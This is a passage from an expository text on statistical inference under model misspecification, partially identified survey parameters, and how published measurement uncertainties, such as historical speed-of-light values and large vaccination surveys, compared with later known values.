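∂ log f/∂θ = x/θ − 1

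∂² log f/∂θ² = −x/θ²

The average slope, μ/θ − 1, is zero when θ is μ, so the pseudo-true value is the real mean. At that value, H is μ/μ², or 1/μ. J is the variance of x/μ, which is 4μ/μ², or 4/μ. Therefore

posterior variance ≈ 1/(nH) = μ/n

sampling variance ≈ J/(nH²) = 4μ/n

The posterior standard deviation is half the sampling standard deviation. A 95% credible set extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations, or 0.98 sampling standard deviations, on each side of the estimate. It therefore contains the mean in about 67% of samples.

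More data don't improve the coverage, which stays at 67%. If the mean is five calls an hour, the two standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.45 after 100 hours, and 0.022 and 0.045 after 10,000. Luo and Ji point out that the gap between the two variance formulas does not close as the sample grows.

A frequentist who trusts the Poisson model will make the same mistake, since the usual standard error based on Fisher information is also √(μ/n). If the calls instead came at nearly regular intervals and their variance were a quarter of the mean, the credible set would be twice as wide as necessary and would contain the mean more than 99.9% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that credible sets can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the real process.

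Huggins and Miller check for excessive confidence without choosing a pseudo-true value. If two research teams collect independent data and each constructs a valid 95% confidence set for the same quantity, both sets contain it with probability 0.95², or 90.25%, so the sets must overlap at least that often. In the helpline example, two 95% credible sets overlap only about 83% of the time. Huggins and Miller simulated a worse case, in which the model assumed a standard deviation of 1 but the data had a standard deviation of 5. They generated six data sets of 100 observations each, and five of the credible sets missed the true mean. Their formula shows that two such sets overlap about 42% of the time. Passing this test isn't enough, since someone who always reported the same set would pass.

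### Müller's sandwich posterior

Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposed replacing the posterior with an artificial normal posterior centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich matrix as its covariance. Müller showed that in large samples, decisions about the pseudo-true value generally have a lower average loss over repeated samples when they are based on this posterior instead of the original one.

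The gain from using the sandwich posterior depends on the decision. Under squared-error loss, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which is the same for both posteriors in a large sample. But suppose the helpline's manager has to budget for the mean number of calls, and each call of shortfall costs nine times as much as each call of excess. The best budget is then the 90th percentile of the posterior. The ordinary posterior gives a safety margin half the right size, and the average loss is about 26% higher than with the sandwich posterior.

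The analyst estimates H and J from the data. For the Poisson model, the sandwich variance then reduces to s²/n, where s is the sample standard deviation of the counts. Its square root is the ordinary standard error of a mean, which uses the scatter in the data instead of the scatter that the model assumes.

Müller's result applies to large samples in which the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal around the pseudo-true value and the posterior is approximately normal around the estimate. It also requires a good estimate of the sandwich matrix, which is hard to get if observations depend on one another. If a burst of calls lasts several hours, s²/n will be too small even though it doesn't use the Poisson assumption. If the days are independent, the analyst can add up the slopes within each day before squaring them. Luo and Ji use the same idea in a version of the infinitesimal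 jackknife for clustered data. It treats each cluster as a single unit, so it needs many clusters, not just many observations.

### Other ways to correct the width

Raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 makes the posterior wider. In the helpline example, a power of 1/4 quadruples the posterior variance, which is the right correction. With several parameters, however, one power may be too large for some and too small for others. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) instead shifts and rescales posterior draws to match the estimator's large-sample distribution. For the helpline, this doubles each draw's distance from the estimate. The corrected sets have valid coverage for any power within a fixed range, but the theory assumes that the number of parameters is fixed and that the target isn't at the edge of its possible values.

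Another approach changes the likelihood itself. *A Bayesian 'sandwich' for variance estimation* (2022) describes Kim's 2002 proposal to build a likelihood from the equations that define the estimator instead of a full model of the data. The resulting posterior has the sandwich variance in large samples.

Huggins and Miller draw bootstrap data sets of M observations from the original n, calculate the posterior for each and average these posteriors into a "bagged" posterior. Its variance is the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior means across the bootstrap data sets. In the helpline example, with M equal to n, these are μ/n and 4μ/n, for a total of 5μ/n, a little more than the correct 4μ/n. A larger M reduces both parts in proportion.

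| Posterior | Coverage of the 95% set if the Poisson model is right | Coverage if the variance is four times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 67% |
| Sandwich | 95% | 95% |
| Bagged, M = n | 99.4% | 97% |
| Bagged, M = 1.25n | 98.7% | 95% |
| Bagged, M = 2n | 95% | 88% |

No single M gives exact coverage in both columns, so the analyst must either accept wider sets or estimate a suitable M from the data. Huggins and Miller prove that bagged posteriors pass the overlap test in large samples if M is at most 2n. The last row shows that this test is weak, because two such sets overlap about 97% of the time even when each contains the mean only 88% of the time.

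Bagging requires computing a new posterior for every bootstrap data set, which is slow for complicated models. Fan and colleagues reduce the computation with variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The most common family treats the parameters as independent, which makes intervals too narrow even when the model is right. If two parameters have a posterior correlation of 0.9, then in large samples the variational variance for each is only 19% of the correct variance, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 61% of the time.

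Fan and colleagues prove that averaging the variational posteriors over bootstrap data sets adds a full sandwich term, which includes the correlations that the simpler family left out. Their theorem requires a log-likelihood that is smooth enough on average near the pseudo-true value, an invertible curvature matrix, and tests that can eventually distinguish distant parameter values from the pseudo-true one. With M equal to n, the variance in the two-parameter example rises to 119% of the correct value, and coverage rises to about 97%. They suggest halving the bagged variances when the model is right, but this is exact only for uncorrelated parameters. In this example, halving would make the variance about 40% too small and reduce coverage to 87%.

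### A correct width around the wrong quantity

The sandwich and the bagged posterior correct the reported precision of the estimate of the pseudo-true value. They don't measure how far that value is from the quantity of interest.

For the helpline's mean, the distance is zero. But suppose the manager wants to know how often an hour passes without any calls. If the mean is 5, the Poisson model gives a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the counts actually follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for bursts, with mean 5 and variance 20, the true probability is 9.9%. After 100 hours, a typical sandwich interval for the mean runs from 4.12 to 5.88, and putting those limits into the Poisson formula gives 0.3% to 1.6%. The interval for the mean has the right coverage, but the interval for quiet hours will almost certainly miss the true probability. Here the manager could find the problem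 by counting the quiet hours, but that wouldn't be possible if the quantity of interest lay outside the range of the data.

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, discuss this problem in economics, where pseudo-true values often differ from the effects researchers want to know. They quote Müller's warning that the pseudo-true parameter "must remain the object of interest" for such inference to make sense. They then ask when a Bayesian who allows for a wrong model would still end up confident in the pseudo-true value. In the class of priors they study, this happens only if the prior treats the model's error as negligible and the analyst still believes the error is as small as possible after the data show that the model is badly wrong. Small changes to such a prior can eliminate this confidence.

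Andrews and colleagues also construct intervals for the true parameter. For example, five methods that should all give the same answer might instead give 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with so much data that sampling error is negligible. If the methods have equal weight, the pseudo-true value is 5, and the interval is Student's t interval applied to the five answers, or about 3.0 to 7.0. The interval widens as the methods disagree more, which makes sense if disagreement is a sign of a bad model.

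Alternatively, one can assume a limit on the total error, for example that the squared errors of the five methods add up to at most 15. The true value must then lie between 4 and 6. But if the answers were more scattered, their disagreement would account for more of the allowed error, so the interval would narrow and eventually become empty. Andrews and colleagues reasonably consider this a drawback of fixed limits.

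The interval guarantees coverage only on average, under priors that treat the methods' five errors as a vector equally likely to point in any direction. Such priors give little probability to errors that are nearly the same for every method. If all the methods share a flaw, their answers can agree closely and produce a narrow interval that misses the true value.

An analyst with outside information can sometimes move the pseudo-true value instead. Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, consider a large data set from the wrong population and a small one from the right population. They train a classifier to tell the two apart and use it to estimate how much more common each observation is in the right population than in the wrong one. They weight each observation's log-likelihood by that ratio, so that the posterior concentrates around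 the pseudo-true value for the right population.

Weighting reduces precision. If one group makes up 80% of the large data set but only 50% of the target population, its members get a weight of 0.625 and everyone else gets 2.5. By the formula Thomas and colleagues use, 1,000 such observations are worth about 640 equally weighted ones. The posterior and sampling variances still differ in general, so the analyst also needs a sandwich correction. Thomas and colleagues treat the estimated weights as known, so the posterior omits uncertainty about them.

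### A survey with missing answers

Sometimes the data can only limit a parameter to a range. Suppose a pollster asks a random sample of 1,000 people a yes-or-no question. Of these, 800 answer and 480 say yes. Let φ be the share of non-respondents who would have said yes. Apart from sampling error, the share of yes answers in the whole population is

share = 0.48 + 0.2φ

The overall proportion of yes answers would be 0.48 if every non-respondent had said no, and 0.68 if every one had said yes. Economists call this range the identified set and say the data partially identify the parameter. A larger survey with the same response rate would estimate the two ends more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

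Many analysts would drop the non-respondents and report 480/800, or 0.60, with a 95% interval of ±0.034. This assumes that non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. The interval shrinks towards a single point as the sample grows, but the true share could still be up to 0.12 below the estimate or 0.08 above it.

If a Bayesian gives φ a flat prior between 0 and 1, the posterior for φ is also flat, because the likelihood does not depend on φ. In a large sample, the posterior for the share is therefore flat between 0.48 and 0.68. Leaving out 2.5% of the probability at each end gives a 95% credible set from 0.485 to 0.675.

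A frequentist confidence set should have its stated coverage wherever the true share lies in the identified set, including at the ends. If the true share is at the lower end, 0.48, random error will put the estimated lower end above it in about half of samples, so the confidence set has to extend past the estimated ends. The true share can be close to only one end at a time, so a margin of 1.645 standard errors at each end is enough for 95% coverage.

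| People asked | 95% credible set with a flat prior on φ | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.477 to 0.682 | 0.454 to 0.704 |
| 100,000 | 0.485 to 0.675 | 0.477 to 0.682 |
| Limit of large samples | 0.485 to 0.675 | 0.48 to 0.68 |

With 1,000 people, sampling error makes even the credible set extend slightly past the estimated bounds. With 100,000, the credible set lies inside the bounds, but the confidence set still extends past them.

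Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers models in which the data can identify the finite list of quantities that determines their distribution, but not the parameter of interest. In the survey, these quantities are the population shares of yes answers, no answers and refusals. In large samples, Bayesian highest-density sets leave out part of the estimated identified set, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond it.

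The data locate the identified set but do not change how the prior distributes probability within it. Suppose one analyst is sure that φ is between 0.5 and 0.7, another is sure that it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and both use flat priors over their ranges. In large samples, the first analyst's 95% credible set runs from 0.581 to 0.619, and the second's runs from 0.521 to 0.559. The two will never agree, however many more people the pollster asks in the same way.

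### Which interval to report

In large samples, the flat-prior credible set always contains the true share if φ is between 0.025 and 0.975, and never does if φ is closer to 0 or 1. Its coverage averaged over the flat prior is 95%, as the average coverage theorem requires. The confidence set's coverage is about 95% when φ is 0 or 1 and nearly 100% otherwise.

In *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2009), Gustafson and Greenland compared Bayesian and frequentist intervals in simulated surveys of 500 people. They described non-response by γ, the difference in log-odds of a yes between non-respondents and respondents. Both methods assumed that γ was between −2 and 2. If 60% of respondents say yes, that range allows anything from 17% to 92% among non-respondents. The Bayesian prior was flat over the range, while the frequentist interval was designed for at least 95% coverage at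 every γ within it. The study also included a naive interval with γ set to zero.

| Real values of γ | Naive coverage | Frequentist coverage | Bayesian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from −2 to 2 | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Evenly spread from −3 to 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |
| Average length of the interval | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

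The naive interval is less than half as long as the others and has by far the worst coverage. Gustafson and Greenland regard it as an extreme Bayesian interval whose prior puts all its probability on γ = 0. A Bayesian analysis with a spread-out prior gives some protection against wrongly assuming that γ = 0, so using a prior can be the more cautious choice in these problems.

They don't claim that either of the other intervals is better in general. The Bayesian interval is shorter, and its average coverage is exactly right if the prior matches the real spread of γ. A research group that runs many surveys and has followed up non-respondents before could reasonably use it. The frequentist interval suits readers who accept the assumed range for γ but have no reason to think some values within it more likely than others. It is also safer if non-response may be extreme, for instance because supporters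 of one side are refusing to take part. Neither interval is reliable if γ often falls outside that range.

The choice matters if someone asks whether a majority would say yes. The confidence set includes values on both sides of 0.5, so it doesn't settle the question. In large samples, the flat prior gives a majority a probability of 90%, since 0.5 lies a tenth of the way from 0.48 to 0.68. That 90% is just the prior probability that φ is more than 0.1, though it looks like a finding about public opinion. It is more helpful to tell readers that, apart from sampling error, there is a majority if more than 10% of the non-respondents would have said yes, because many readers will have a view on whether that is true.

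Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the credible set together with the estimated identified set and information about the prior within the identified set. Readers can then see how much of the answer came from the data, and those with different priors can work out their own credible sets.

The pollster could also follow up with 50 of the 200 non-respondents, chosen at random. If all 50 answered, the pollster could estimate φ with a standard error of at most about 0.07. Multiplying by 0.2 gives a standard error of at most about 0.014 in the overall share, or a 95% margin of about ±0.03, in addition to the original sampling error. These 50 interviews would narrow the range far more than another million conducted in the original way.

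## How published error bars compare with later knowledge

We can check how often published intervals contain the true value only after someone has measured the same quantity much more accurately or counted it directly. Physicists have a long record of such comparisons. Researchers can check surveys against election results and official counts.

### Old measurements and later values

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared older measurements with the much more precise values available later. If the error bars are accurate, the later value should fall outside the older result's 98% interval, which for normal errors extends 2.33 standard deviations on each side, 2% of the time. It fell outside for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with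 a median of 14%.

If the errors were normal but larger than stated, a miss rate of 7% would mean that the real standard deviation was about 1.3 times the reported one. The factor would be 1.6 for a miss rate of 14% and about 4 for 57%. The seven sets are small, so their percentages are rough (one miss in 14 is 7%), but all of them are above 2%.

Physicists later found the cause of some large errors in published measurements. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Other discrepancies were never explained. Six measurements made before 1973 of a parameter describing a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well with each other, but later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

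The statistician W. J. Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the stated error. He thought the stated errors were no more related to the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory" was.

### The speed of light

Henrion and Fischhoff examined measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, among other series. Since 1983 the speed has been defined as exactly 299,792.458 km/s, based on measurements good to about a metre per second, so we can calculate how far off the earlier results were. The first result in the table is from Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, and the rest are from Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*.

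| Result | Value (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Error | Error as a multiple of stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornu, 1876 | 300,400 | 300 | +608 | 2.0 |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 | 4.1 |
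| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 | 1.0 |

The four measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 were all too low, though most were not far off relative to their published error bars. Averaging them with weights of 1/variance, as if their errors were independent, gives a value that is 19 km/s too low, with a standard error of 4.6 km/s. The average is therefore more than four standard errors from the truth, while each of the four results is fewer of its own standard errors away. The American physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, arrived at a similar result in 1942.

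The four results also agreed so closely that independent errors of the stated sizes would produce such agreement only about 1% of the time. Birge himself noticed this excessive agreement in 1957, when he looked back at eight results from six investigators and four methods. In his view, a new apparatus usually gives results far from the accepted value at first. The investigator looks for and corrects faults until the result is close to the accepted value, and then "he stops!" Physicists call the resulting agreement a bandwagon effect.

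The ±6 for the 1935 result was Birge's own figure. He had separated the nearly 3,000 readings into "good" and "bad" ones, and 6 km/s was the standard deviation of the good ones. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3 km/s, which would put the modern value only 1.4 standard deviations away. Both figures describe the scatter of single readings. The standard error of the mean, 13.3 divided by the square root of 3,000, would have been only 0.24 km/s for a result that was 18.5 km/s too low.

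### Comparing measurements with one another

Most quantities have no later value good enough to serve as the truth. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, avoided the need for one by comparing measurements of the same quantity in pairs. For results x1 and x2 with stated uncertainties u1 and u2, he calculated

z = |x1 − x2|/√(u1² + u2²)

The statistic z is the absolute difference between two independent results for the same quantity, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are normal, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and 5 in about one pair in two million.

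Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The medical data came from trials that the Cochrane collaboration had reviewed, and the physics data from standard compilations. He also used interlaboratory studies, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing each other's results.

| Data | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 | Value that 5% of pairs exceed |
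|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Interlaboratory | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 |
| Normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0% | 1.96 |

Error bars that were all too small by the same factor could not produce this pattern. Multiplying every error bar by about 1.8 would match the last column for the medical data, but with normal errors, only about two pairs in 100 million would then have a z above 10. The actual share is 0.3%. Student's t distributions with about two to three degrees of freedom fit the data much better. They look much like a normal curve near the centre, but large deviations are far more common. Researchers therefore judge the size of their ordinary errors fairly well, and the problem is the occasional very large error.

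Bailey attributes the heavy tails to how researchers look for systematic errors, which is by changing the conditions and checking whether the results agree. They will probably find a large error this way, but they can miss one that affects all the checks in the same way. In his model, the tails get thinner with more independent checks, and the observed tails are heavy enough to imply very few independent checks. This is plausible because real checks share people, equipment and theory. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly for 35 years, and several of the institute's values for nuclear half-lives disagreed with other laboratories' values for some years before anyone found the cause.

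The pairwise test can understate errors because an error shared by two results cancels when we subtract one from the other. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than results published far apart, which is consistent with a bandwagon effect. The test can also overstate errors in medicine, where two trials may get different results because their patients differ. The largest inconsistency in the medical data concerned fever after whooping cough vaccines, and probably arose from differences in the populations and in how the trials defined and recorded minor reactions.

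### What more data can reduce

Suppose m laboratories each take r readings. A single reading has a standard deviation of σ, each laboratory has its own error with standard deviation λ, and the method has an error c that all the laboratories share. The mean squared error of the overall average is

MSE = σ²/(mr) + λ²/m + c²

Taking more readings in the same laboratories reduces only the first term. Adding laboratories reduces the first two terms, but neither step affects c. If σ is 10, λ is 2 and c is 1, one laboratory with 25 readings has an RMSE of 3, and more readings cannot bring it below √5, or about 2.24. Eight laboratories with 25 readings each have an RMSE of about 1.41, and adding more laboratories cannot bring it below 1.

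The error c may come from the theory that links a reading to the quantity of interest. For example, physicists can measure the radius of the proton from the light that a special form of hydrogen absorbs, but the calculation needs more than 20 theoretical corrections. A mistake in any of them would affect the result even if the measurement were perfect.

### Large samples that are not random

In surveys, the corresponding error comes from who responds. Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. In a population of N people, Y is the answer each person would give, and R is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The sample has n people, so the average of R over the population is f = n/N.

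The sample mean is the total of Y among respondents divided by n. This equals the population average of RY divided by f. Subtracting the true mean gives

error = avg(RY)/f − avg(Y) = [avg(RY) − avg(R)avg(Y)]/f

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

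error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σY

where σY is the standard deviation of the answers. Sampling at random makes ρ zero on average, with a typical size of about 1/√N. If people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ can settle at some other value, and a larger sample then reduces the error only by raising f, the share of the population in the sample.

A simple random sample of size k has a mean squared error of about σY²/k if the population is much larger. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the effective sample size:

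k = f/((1 − f)ρ²)

Meng compared a large 2016 election survey with the actual results and estimated that ρ for voting for Donald Trump was about −0.005. He then considered a survey of 1% of eligible voters (f = 0.01), or about 2.3 million people. Its effective sample size would be 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400.

For a candidate with about half the vote, this correlation between supporting the candidate and responding makes the estimate wrong by 2.5 percentage points, although the usual 95% margin for 2.3 million respondents is ±0.06 points. This seemingly negligible correlation would arise if 0.95% of the candidate's supporters responded and 1.05% of everyone else did.

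The formula describes the error but can't be used to correct it without knowing ρ, which can't be estimated from the respondents' answers alone. Meng could estimate ρ only because the election had provided the true value. Before the election, the strict bounds for missing answers would have been nearly useless, since 99% of the answers were missing.

### Vaccination surveys in 2021

US surveys of COVID-19 vaccination offered another such check, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the people vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with those counts. In May 2021, two of them greatly overestimated the share of adults who had received at least one dose:

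| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 | Random sample with a typical error that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | +17 points | about 8 people |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | +14 points | about 12 people |

The last column assumes that 60% of adults had received a dose, close to the CDC's count. An error of 0.17 gives a sample size of 0.6 × 0.4/0.17², or about 8. Bradley and colleagues similarly describe the Facebook survey as no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

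The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses a week, from an online panel recruited by random sampling. Its estimates were much closer to the CDC's count. Its margins of error were far wider than those of the two large surveys, and much more realistic.

The CDC's counts also contain errors. Bradley and colleagues allowed for the counts being 5% too high or too low, which puts the Facebook survey's error between 14 and 20 points. Any error in that range is far larger than the margin of about ±0.2 points that a random sample of 250,000 would have.

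Meng's formula gives a ρ of only about 0.01 for the Facebook survey. The estimate was off by as much as it would have been if vaccinated adults were a little over twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated ones. The survey's organizers weighted the responses by age and sex but not by education or race. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, and its survey's error was almost as large, so the missing weights can explain only part of the Facebook survey's error.

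The two large surveys came within a few points of each other. Someone without the CDC's counts could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation. The same surveys also asked unvaccinated people whether they intended to get vaccinated, and no official count of intentions exists.

### Judging accuracy without the true value

If accuracy means closeness to the truth, researchers can't check an uncertainty against a truth they don't know. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this the problem of unknowability. His main example is the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics. Its recommended values have converged since 1941, but several times, such as between 1950 and 1952, the value jumped so far that successive error bars didn't overlap. At least one error bar in each such pair must have missed the true value, and the latest one could miss it too.

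The series for this constant has now ended. *Physical Constants* (Robinson and Zyla, 2026) lists the constant among those with defined values, such as the speed of light. The 2014 recommended value differs from the defined one by about 1.4 times its stated uncertainty, so that error bar was reasonable. For quantities that are still uncertain, researchers have several partial substitutes for the true value.

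Researchers can measure the quantity by an independent method. Four methods had supported the low value for the speed of light before wartime radar showed that it was wrong. Carl Aslakson was trying to improve Shoran, an American system that calculated distances from the travel time of radio signals. He found that its distances disagreed with ground surveys, checked the equipment, and finally worked backwards to the speed that would remove the disagreement, 299,792.4 km/s. At the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair had separately analysed the discrepancies and found that they depended on distance, as they would if the assumed speed of light were wrong. Her result implied a speed of 299,792.3 km/s. Neither had set out to measure the speed of light, so they had less reason than a physicist to stop at the accepted value.

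Researchers can also hide the answer from themselves. In a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a particle like the electron but heavier, an outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data, each adding another secret shift. They removed the shift in the clock only after they had compared results and decided to publish. Hiding the answer prevents analysts from stopping when their result matches the value they expected, but it can't reveal a flaw in the apparatus.

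When results disagree, a reviewer can widen the error bar on the average. Suppose two laboratories report 10 ± 1 and 14 ± 1. The average is 12, with a standard error of 0.71. Each result is two of its own standard errors from the average, so the squared deviations add up to 8, when we would expect about 1. Particle physicists multiply the average's standard error by the square root of the ratio of 8 to 1, which gives ±2. The Particle Data Group's *History plots* (2024) shows error bars with and without this "scale factor".

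The adjustment works only if the results visibly disagree. For the four speed-of-light results from 1935 to 1941, the same ratio is about 0.04, so a reviewer would have had no reason to widen the error bars.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, proposed multiplying new error bars by a safety factor based on the size of past errors in the same field. By his fitted curves, a 95% interval should be about twice the usual width for physical constants and about four times for population and energy forecasts. These factors may still be too small, since he left out the most extreme errors, including about a quarter of the energy forecasts. He also had to assume that forecasters meant their low and high figures to contain the true value 68% of the time. His data on neutron lifetime suggest that experience alone doesn't correct overconfidence, because the errors and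 the error bars both shrank over the years and the ratio of error to error bar didn't improve.

Measurement scientists usually estimate each source of error separately. JCGM's guide calls an evaluation Type A if it is based on the statistics of repeated observations, and Type B if it is based on anything else, such as a calibration certificate or an expert's judgement. Suppose 25 weighings give a standard error of 0.2 g, and the experimenter judges that the scale's bias could be up to 5 g in either direction. A uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of 5/√3, or 2.89 g. The combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 2.89²), or about 2.9 g, almost all of it from the judgement about bias.

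Reporting the combined figure is far more honest than reporting ±0.2 g, but that figure no longer describes only how the estimate would vary over repeated weighings. It is closer to a Bayesian statement with a prior for the bias, and the records from physics suggest that experimenters are often too optimistic about how large the bias could be.

### Safety or precision

Grégis describes how the physicists who "adjust" the constants, which means combining the best available measurements into one consistent set of recommended values, long disagreed about whether to report larger uncertainties. Some of them wanted an uncertainty to be a safe claim about accuracy that later results would be unlikely to contradict, while others defended smaller uncertainties.

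Overly wide error bars cause problems because physicists use uncertainties both to compare results and to combine them. In the example with results of 10 and 14, error bars of ±1 put the results 2.8 standard deviations apart, and someone would probably look for the cause. If both laboratories had doubled their error bars to be safe, the results would be only 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a real error might go unnoticed. If only the second laboratory had doubled its error bar, its weight in the average would fall from a half to a fifth, and the average would move from 12 to 10.8. The less cautious laboratory's result would get more weight whether or not it was more accurate.

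According to Grégis, the physicists who defend tight uncertainties have a different idea of accuracy, as something a field achieves gradually by finding and correcting its errors. On this view, a recommended value that later turns out to be wrong was still useful if its small error bar helped to expose the mistake. This is reasonable for physicists who expect better measurements within a few years, but an engineer who has to use today's value can't wait for the correction and would be better off with the safe interval. Listing the components of the uncertainty separately, as JCGM recommends, lets each of them calculate the figure they need.

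Isaac also argues that pursuing precision is one of the best ways to find systematic errors. Experimenters can measure scatter without a physical theory, but they have to think of a systematic effect before they can estimate it. Reducing the scatter also makes discrepancies visible. Birge's value for the speed of light was too low by 55 parts per million, or about 16 metres over a distance of 300 km. Radar measurements that scattered by 100 metres would hide this error, but measurements that scattered by a few metres would show it clearly.

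Experimenters can sometimes turn a systematic error into scatter. One team wanted to measure the gravitational attraction between two gold spheres, each about a millimetre in size. People and vehicles nearby also attracted the spheres, with forces that nobody could calculate. The team moved one sphere back and forth at a regular rate and looked for a force that varied at the same rate. The other forces then became noise, which the team could reduce by collecting more data.

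Precision had also helped establish the wrong value. The 1935 measurement was reported as more precise than any before it, and Birge trusted it partly for that reason. Aslakson's measurements revealed the error because they were precise and he could compare them with ground surveys. The two large vaccination surveys were also very precise, but their error became clear only when they were compared with the CDC's counts.

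### Investigating uncertainty without a number

Beauchemin and Staley ask whether a measurement needs a stated uncertainty. They argue that it needs an investigation, though not necessarily one that produces a number, of how the result might have differed under other reasonable choices of method, because otherwise people working in other conditions can't rely on the result.

Their examples are early measurements of the speed of light. In 1849, Hippolyte Fizeau sent a beam between the teeth of a spinning wheel to a distant mirror, and calculated the speed of light from the rates of rotation at which the returning beam disappeared or reappeared. He gave no uncertainty, but he varied the aperture, the distance and the speed of the wheel, and averaged 28 measurements. He chose this method to avoid the astronomical assumptions behind earlier values, such as the astronomer James Bradley's from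 1728. Bradley estimated the error in his star positions at 2 seconds of arc, but never calculated the resulting error in the speed of light.

Alfred Cornu repeated Fizeau's experiment in the 1870s and wrote a 300-page report, with at least 75 pages about possible errors. His ±300 km/s was the 0.1% precision he had aimed for, not an uncertainty in the modern sense. He had argued that each source of error was small enough to be consistent with that target, but he didn't add the sources together. Several errors that are each within a limit can add up to more than it, and his result was about 600 km/s too high.

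Beauchemin and Staley are right that readers learn more from Fizeau's checks than they would have from an error bar calculated only from the scatter of his 28 results. But other people can later find out whether an error bar was right, which they can't do with a description of checks. Henrion and Fischhoff could count misses only because earlier physicists had published intervals.
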